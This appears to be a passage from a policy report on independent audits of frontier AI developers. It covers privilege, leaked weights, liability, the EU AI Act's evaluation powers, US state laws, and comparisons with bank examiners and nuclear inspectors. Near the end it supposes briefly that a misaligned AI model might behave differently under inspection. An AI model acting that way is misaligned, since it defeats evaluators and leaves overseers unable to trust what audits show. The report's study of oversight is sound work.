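The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave legal bills and committee minutes to the Defense Department's audit agency, which was checking MIT's contracts. When the tax authorities asked for the same papers, MIT claimed privilege. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that MIT had given up the privilege by sharing the papers with the audit agency.

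Documents that a company prepares for a lawsuit have separate, stronger protection, which the company generally loses only by showing them to an opponent or making it likely that an opponent will get them. In 2010 another appeals court held that Dow Chemical had kept this protection when it showed such documents to its financial auditor, Deloitte. Sharing them with an AI auditor who plans to publish would be riskier, because Deloitte had to keep its client's information confidential.

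Developers therefore have good reason to withhold legal advice from embedded auditors, as Anthropic does. California is suing OpenAI over its safety incidents, and could demand any legal memo about them that OpenAI had shown to an auditor. But privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so an auditor can read an incident's logs and interview the engineers without seeing what the lawyers wrote. A developer that copied its lawyers into every safety discussion and then claimed privilege over all of it would be abusing the rule.

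Giving an auditor access to internal messages makes accidental disclosure of privileged material likely, because one channel can contain both engineering discussion and legal advice. Downloading the weights does not carry this risk. The contract can require the auditor to stop reading and return any privileged material it comes across. If the developer has taken sensible precautions, a court may well decide that an accidental disclosure did not waive privilege.

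Lawyers can sometimes extend privilege to an expert they hire to help them give advice. A developer could hire an AI auditor this way, but the developer would then decide whether anyone else saw the findings, which defeats the purpose of an independent audit.

### Whether a licence binds a stranger

An auditor who leaks model weights breaks the contract. People who then download the weights from a file-sharing site never agreed to a contract or licence, so neither binds them, though another law might.

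If copyright protects a model's weights, anyone who copies a leaked weights file without permission infringes it. But American copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), and an automatic process calculates the weights. Developers could argue that their engineers' choices of data and settings are creative enough to count as human authorship. No American court appears to have decided the question. Copyright more clearly protects human-written code that leaks along with the weights.

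Under trade secret law, a person who acquires a secret knowing, or having reason to know, that somebody obtained it improperly can be liable without having signed anything. This would cover a competitor that picks up model weights in the first hours of a leak. But once the weights are generally known, people who obtain them are no longer taking a secret, so the developer's rights against strangers are weakest after the largest leaks.

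### Who pays after a leak

The developer can first claim against the auditor under the contract. It may also claim damages for trade secret theft if the auditor deliberately took or disclosed the weights, and if the theft was wilful and malicious, an American court can award up to twice the amount on top of those damages. Neither claim is worth much if the auditor can't pay. If an auditor insured for $10 million lost a model that had cost $78 million to train, the reported figure for GPT-4, the developer would bear at least $68 million of that cost, not counting lost sales.

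A leaked model could also harm members of the public, for instance if criminals used it to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital could sue both the developer and the auditor for negligence, and a limit on liability in their contract would not bind it. The hospital would have to show that they owed it a duty of care and that their carelessness caused the harm, which is difficult when a criminal acted in between. Courts have little experience of such cases, so the outcome is hard to predict.

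The clearest legal limits apply to personal data. Under the GDPR, a person harmed by unlawful processing can recover full compensation from any organisation responsible, which can then claim a share from the others. Organisations must also report most leaks of personal data to a regulator within 72 hours, so an auditor has to tell the developer about a leak immediately.

Blame for a leak can be harder to assign after onsite access than after a download. Onsite, the developer chooses the laptops, sets the permissions and keeps the logs, so an auditor can argue that the developer's own security failed. After a download, the auditor controls all of this and will find it harder to blame anyone else.

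### What safe harbours cover

A safe harbour is a promise not to take action against people who stay within certain limits. In May 2022 the US Justice Department adopted one when it told its prosecutors not to charge researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, for testing security in good faith. The policy gives researchers no rights they can enforce in court and does not stop a company from suing. Because it covers people looking for security flaws, a study of whether a chatbot is politically biased might not qualify.

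Researchers have also asked for an exception to the US ban on breaking digital locks that protect copyrighted works. In October 2024 the Library of Congress renewed an exception for security research but rejected a new one for studying bias and other faults in generative AI. The Copyright Office found that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their platforms, such as the power to close an account, and that an exception to copyright law wouldn't change this.

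Some developers promise not to sue people who report security flaws under their published policies. These promises help researchers who test a public product without permission. They cannot release anyone from export or privacy law, and they do not protect against claims by a third party, such as a user whose data the researcher saw. They also do not usually excuse someone who breaks a signed confidentiality agreement.

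An onsite auditor or a licensed recipient of weights already has permission, so they need a clear contract more than a safe harbour. An onsite auditor can still break the US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people violate one of its main provisions if they enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, but not if they misuse files they were allowed to open. An auditor who follows a lead into a restricted folder could therefore be in more legal trouble than one who misuses files in an open folder. Developers can prevent honest mistakes by making the technical permissions match the agreed scope.

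### The laws side by side

| Law | Onsite work | Gated download |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Confidentiality agreements and access controls should preserve the secret | The same, if the developer chooses recipients carefully; a public leak probably ends it |
| Export control | Showing controlled technology to a foreign auditor counts as an export to their country | Sending weights abroad is an export; passing them on is another |
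| Personal data | Reading conversations or training data needs a legal basis | The weights may themselves contain personal data |
| Securities | High exposure to plans and unreleased products; a trading ban is sensible | Lower exposure, mostly to what an unreleased model can do |
| Legal privilege | Showing legal advice usually ends the privilege | Not affected, unless the developer also sends legal documents |
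| Copyright and licences | The auditor has no copy of the weights to license | Contract binds the recipient; whether anything binds strangers after a leak is uncertain |
| Liability | Shared control of the machines makes fault harder to assign | Falls mainly on the auditor, who may be unable to pay |
| Research safe harbours | Add little to a clear contract; opening restricted files can still be a crime | Add little to a clear contract; do not excuse passing on the weights |

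## Laws that give outsiders a right of access

Auditors now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies agreed to have them. A few laws let outsiders require access, but most cover documents more clearly than the model itself. The European Union's AI Act gives the strongest right of access.

### The EU's power to evaluate a model

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, evaluate those models. The Office can do so to check whether a developer is following the Act, if the information it has requested is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning dangers serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

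The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can demand access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Its request must state the purpose, the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing. Under the Act, these fines can reach 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 does not mention weights, activations or fine-tuning, so a developer might have offered an ordinary API and argued that this was enough. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) makes that argument much harder. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, and lists what the Commission may request:

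- an API, or "internal access";
- the source code and the weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during use, which would presumably cover reading and steering activations;
- every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

The developer may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also set a minimum speed and capacity, so a developer can't comply by offering an interface too slow to use. On paper, this access goes further than AL3, the deepest of the three access levels described earlier, and further than anything OpenAI has publicly agreed to give an auditor.

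The regulation does not settle whether "access to model weights" includes taking a copy. The Commission has to specify the means and conditions of access in each decision, and they have to suit the aim of the evaluation. Experts can fine-tune a model and read its activations on the developer's machines, so the Commission would probably struggle to justify a download unless it had reason to distrust those machines.

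The Commission can also order a developer to disable logs that record its access, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. This deals with a weakness of ordinary onsite audits, in which the developer can study the auditor's tests afterwards. However, the logs would help catch an expert who stole something. An independent body could hold them instead, though the regulation does not provide for such a body.

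### Who may carry out an EU evaluation

A developer can object to an expert whom the Commission appoints by submitting reasons why the expert fails the Act's criteria, but the Commission decides. Under the contracts described earlier, by contrast, OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify the expert. But METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which have the most practice at this work, all have agreements with OpenAI, so the Commission would have to examine their independence most closely.

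The Commission must also assess the expert's information security in advance. Experts must maintain that security throughout the appointment and keep what they see confidential, and the regulation gives them no right to publish. The EU system gives outsiders much deeper access than most contracts do, but the results go to a regulator, which decides what the public learns.

If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it, but neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation lets officials force their way into its offices. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the Act appears to have been breached, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. A developer about to launch a model may fear such an order more than a fine years later.

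In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) welcomed the initiative on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks. The Commission has only been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, so it is still unclear how much of the listed access it will demand.

### What the code of practice means by "appropriate"

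Most outside testing in Europe will probably happen under the general-purpose AI code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. A developer can use the code to show that it meets its duties under the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Under the safety chapter, signatories should have independent outsiders evaluate a model that poses systemic risk, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed or the developer looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Evaluators should get appropriate access to the model, such as to its activations, gradients and logits. They should also get relevant information and enough time, and the code suggests at least 20 business days.

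The word "appropriate" gives the developer a lot of discretion. A developer could decide that a black-box test is appropriate for a new model, and an auditor who disagreed would have no right to appeal. The AI Office could challenge the decision, but probably only after the test was over.

The code also covers research after release. Signatories should give a sufficient number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chain-of-thought, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. They can choose to provide this access through an API, on their own premises, on hardware they supply, or by publishing the weights.

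Signatories also promise not to retaliate against any of these evaluators who follow certain rules. One rule lets the developer delay publication of a vulnerability, generally by no more than 30 business days. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published terms do not include this limit.

### What the Digital Services Act adds

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines, with extra duties for those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It does not cover AI models as such, but it shows how a law can give access to a company's systems to outsiders hired by neither the company nor the government.

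Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply to a national regulator for a large platform's internal data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that the data is necessary for studying systemic risks, and be able to keep it secure. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. A platform that asks for changes must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides whether to change the request.

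Researchers vetted under the DSA must publish their results free of charge. The AI Act has no equivalent procedure, so an academic who wants to study a closed model's activations still has to ask the developer. Extending the DSA's procedure to AI models would give small institutions a route to access that doesn't depend on their relations with a company. It would also make the models harder to secure, because there are more vetted academics than Commission-appointed experts.

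The DSA also requires large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year and to give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. Commission officials can also inspect the premises, bring outside experts, and ask for explanations of algorithms. If a company resists, national authorities have to help, with police if necessary. The maximum fine for refusing an inspection is 1% of turnover, lower than the AI Act's 3% for refusing access to a model, but the power to enter premises makes refusal harder.

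The Commission has used some of these powers. In January 2025 it asked the social network X for internal documents on its recommendation system and for access to some of its technical interfaces. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The fine came two years after the Commission opened its investigation in December 2023, and an AI developer may replace a model several times in that period.

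### An audit required by law in Illinois

Illinois became the third American state with a comprehensive law on frontier models, after California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. It requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, which the other two states' laws do not, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

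The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to be audited if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Audits start in 2028. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

Illinois law gives the auditor a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. For security reasons, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises, sign confidentiality terms, and accept limits on taking notes and copying or removing materials.

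The law does not mention access to the model or its weights. An auditor could argue that the model is a material necessary for the audit, while a developer could reply that "material" means documents. The interpretation matters because the audit checks whether the developer complies with the law and with its own published safety framework.

Suppose a developer's framework commits it to releasing a model only if the model's filters block at least 95% of dangerous requests, and its records show that they blocked 970 out of 1,000. An auditor with the records can confirm that the developer ran the test and did the arithmetic correctly. To find out whether the 1,000 requests were too easy, the auditor would have to test the model on harder ones. A developer that reads "materials" narrowly could prevent the auditor from doing this.

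The auditor also can't hold the developer to commitments it hasn't made. The developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and it must comply with the framework. If it commits to giving outsiders fine-tuning access, the auditor can check that they received it, but a developer that commits only to API access can comply by providing just that.

Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and describe and justify the redactions. It must also send the redacted copy to the state emergency agency and the attorney general. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report, although the developer must keep it while the model is in use and for five years afterwards. But the law exempts unredacted reports that the state holds from public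 records requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to see some of them.

Under another clause, making a model available to someone mainly for research or evaluation does not count as deploying it. A developer can send weights to an auditor without first publishing the transparency report required for deployment.

### California and New York

California took a different approach in September 2026 by regulating auditors without requiring audits. SB 813 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider their technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. Its procedures for withdrawing a designation must consider cybersecurity lapses.

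SB 813 explicitly does not require developers to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit, and it does not specify what a developer must show an auditor. It does give developers a small incentive to be audited, because an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A developer might give deeper access to have a stronger audit to show a court, or choose a shallow audit because the law sets no minimum.

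AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, auditors must register before offering or conducting the audits the law covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors, who may not punish their staff for whistleblowing. The official digest of the law lists many duties for auditors but no right of access.

These laws could still make access easier to get. Developers often cite doubts about an auditor's competence, security or conflicts of interest, and a state designation would address some of them. But the developer still decides how much access to give, even to an auditor that has paid its fees and passed the state's checks.

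New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report how much they used outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A developer that used none can apparently comply by saying so. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the original act would have required a third party to review the developer's safety plan and would have let the state's attorney general see the unredacted plan. Under the final act, developers send their reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

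The office can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it might later ask for more detail about outside tests. A bill introduced in the New York State Senate would also add third-party verification that developers follow their own frameworks. New York City's law on hiring tools already requires an independent bias audit but does not specify what access a vendor must give the auditor.

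### Federal proposals and the White House accord

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the two California laws but want Congress to set national standards, according to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the company would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments, with consistent rules on assessors' qualifications, on security and on access to highly sensitive information. OpenAI therefore accepts in principle that a law could require access, though it hasn't specified how much.

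Two members of Congress, one from each party, have released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, an early text that legislators circulate for comment and that has no legal force. DLA Piper cites it as evidence that lawmakers outside Illinois are considering independent audits.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is closer to a promise than a law, and no court can enforce it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord doesn't specify what access the auditor gets, so it would be hard to accuse a company of breaking it by giving its auditor only an API.

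| Measure | Who can get access | What it covers | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission and experts it appoints | Potentially everything an employee can reach, including weights | The Commission |
| Code of practice | Outside evaluators the developer selects | "Appropriate" access to the model | Partly the developer, with a limit on delays |
| Digital Services Act | Officials, required auditors and vetted researchers | Platform data; also premises for officials and auditors | Researchers must publish |
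| Illinois law | An auditor the developer hires | All necessary materials; the model is not mentioned | The developer, which may redact |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody by right | No access provision | Left to the parties |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody by right | Developer reports its use of outside evaluators | The developer |
| White House accord | An external auditor | No specified depth of access | Left to the parties |

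### Government institutes that rely on agreement

The UK AI Security Institute is probably the most experienced government body in this field, but it has no legal power to demand access to a model and depends on agreements with developers. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024.

The British institute has sometimes had more access than an ordinary customer could get. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described giving government testers non-public details of their safeguards and versions of their systems with some protections removed. OpenAI also let the testers see the reasoning of the model that monitors for misuse. This is roughly AL1 access plus some of the information and filter responses of AL2. The public accounts do not mention gradients or a copy of the weights.

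The agreements are mostly private, so outsiders can't tell what the institute asked for and didn't get. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had not yet given the institute access to their new models before release, several months after agreeing in principle to such testing at a summit in Britain. Access has improved since then, but an institute that depends on developers' goodwill has the same reason as METR to avoid offending them. Its advantages over a non-profit include public funding and the ability to handle classified information, which make it better placed to assess dangers such as biological weapons.

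### Resident examiners in large banks

Anthropic compares its embedded auditors to bank examiners, but American law gives bank examiners the power to examine all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. Teams of examiners review the largest banks all year. Banks fund this through fees to the regulator, which sets the fees and employs the examiners, so a bank cannot cut its examiner's pay after a bad review.

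Congress also lets banks show legal advice to their examiners without losing legal privilege against anyone else. An AI developer that shows legal advice to an auditor probably loses that privilege, and only a change in the law could give it the same protection.

Examiners stationed at a bank full-time can still miss problems. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on complex trades made in London, although dozens of examiners were assigned to the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left information out of its reports and that examiners had missed warning signs. Examiners who spend years at one bank may also grow too sympathetic to it. Regulators can rotate them between banks, and senior examiners have to wait a year before taking a job at a bank they examined.

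Bank examiners' reports and ratings are confidential, and even the bank may not publish them. Secrecy may be sensible for banks because a poor rating could start a run. A similar rule for AI would prevent METR from publishing findings about Anthropic, as it can now.

### Nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, inspects nuclear sites to check that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. Each country declares its material. Inspectors then count and measure it, fix seals to containers and leave cameras running between visits. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so it knows how large a discrepancy it needs to detect.

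This method works only for material the agency knows about. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. The agency responded with an agreement called the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more locations, usually with 24 hours' notice. A country can ask for "managed access", which lets it, for instance, cover equipment or screens that would reveal commercial secrets, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question.

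The strength of a legal right of access depends on what happens after a refusal. In 1993 North Korea refused to let the International Atomic Energy Agency carry out a special inspection of two sites. The agency's board reported the refusal to the UN Security Council, but the inspectors never got in, and North Korea later built nuclear weapons.

| Feature | Bank examiners | IAEA inspectors | Use for AI developers |
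|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | All year at the largest banks | Repeated visits, with seals and cameras in between | Carries over well, particularly for models in training |
| What they check | Capital, loans and how the bank manages risk | Whether declared nuclear material is still there | Risk management carries over; inspectors can count chips but not copies of weights |
| Protection of secrets | Confidential findings; shared legal advice stays privileged | Managed access | Both could carry over, but privilege needs a new law |
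| After a refusal | Penalties, and in extreme cases loss of control of the bank | Report to the Security Council | EU fines or interim measures; elsewhere mostly bad publicity |
| Funding | Fees from banks | Mostly member countries | Fees would suit the few large developers |

Bank examination is a better guide than nuclear inspection to most of what embedded auditors do, because examiners and auditors both have to judge how a company handles risks that nobody can measure exactly. Nuclear inspection is a better guide for narrower questions, such as whether a developer is using more chips for training than it declared. A misaligned AI model might behave differently under inspection, which bank and nuclear inspectors don't have to check for, so AI inspectors would need tests for this as well as a right of entry.

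### The case for compulsory access

When audits are voluntary, the developers that cause the most concern can refuse them. A developer that invites auditors bears the cost and risks bad publicity, while a less careful competitor avoids both. A legal duty to grant access would apply to both developers.

A right of access would also reduce the pressure on auditors to censor themselves. An auditor the company can't exclude has less to lose by publishing a harsh finding, at least if a regulator appointed the auditor. The Illinois law doesn't achieve this fully, because developers choose their own auditors and can replace them the next year.

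Developers could reply that voluntary access has produced more than access required by law. METR's six researchers have access at Anthropic that no American law requires, and they can publish what they find. If a law set a lower standard, lawyers might advise companies to provide no more than it requires, and employees might treat an inspector as an opponent and volunteer less. This is a real risk for a law that sets only a minimum for documents, but a weaker objection to the EU regulation, which allows the Commission to ask for everything an employee has.

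### The objections on security, cost and state capacity

Security is the strongest objection to giving governments copies of model weights, because every extra holder makes a leak more likely. Governments are also attractive targets for spies, and an agency might use a model for its own intelligence work. But a legal right of access does not have to involve a download. Illinois lets the developer insist on onsite review, and the Commission can choose employee-level access on the developer's systems.

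Governments can also make contradictory demands. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. If the EU's rules had been in force then and the Commission had requested access to those models, Anthropic could have faced a fine in Europe for refusing European experts and penalties in the United States for admitting them. The two governments could agree to exempt official evaluators, but a developer can't create that exemption by contract.

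The cost of an audit seems modest for large developers. If an audit takes six specialists four months, and each costs $300,000 a year, their time comes to $600,000, or 0.12% of the $500 million in revenue at which the Illinois duty begins. Computing power could cost more, and the developer's staff also have to spend time answering questions. The cost rises if every jurisdiction requires its own audit. SB 813 directs California's agency to reduce duplication by accepting audits done for similar requirements where practicable, which would help if other states did the same.

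A lack of **state capacity** may be a harder problem than security or cost. Few people can interpret a frontier model's activations or judge a training run, and AI companies pay them far more than most governments can. The European Commission says members of its scientific panel should be adequately paid and independent of every AI provider, but independence rules exclude many of the qualified people. A regulator without its own experts would have to rely on the non-profits that now work under contract with developers.

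If a government charged developers fees, as bank regulators charge banks, it could pay its staff closer to market salaries. It could also start with the few companies that train the most capable models and require less of everyone else. Until governments have enough staff, a broad right of access could produce a lot of material that nobody has time to read.
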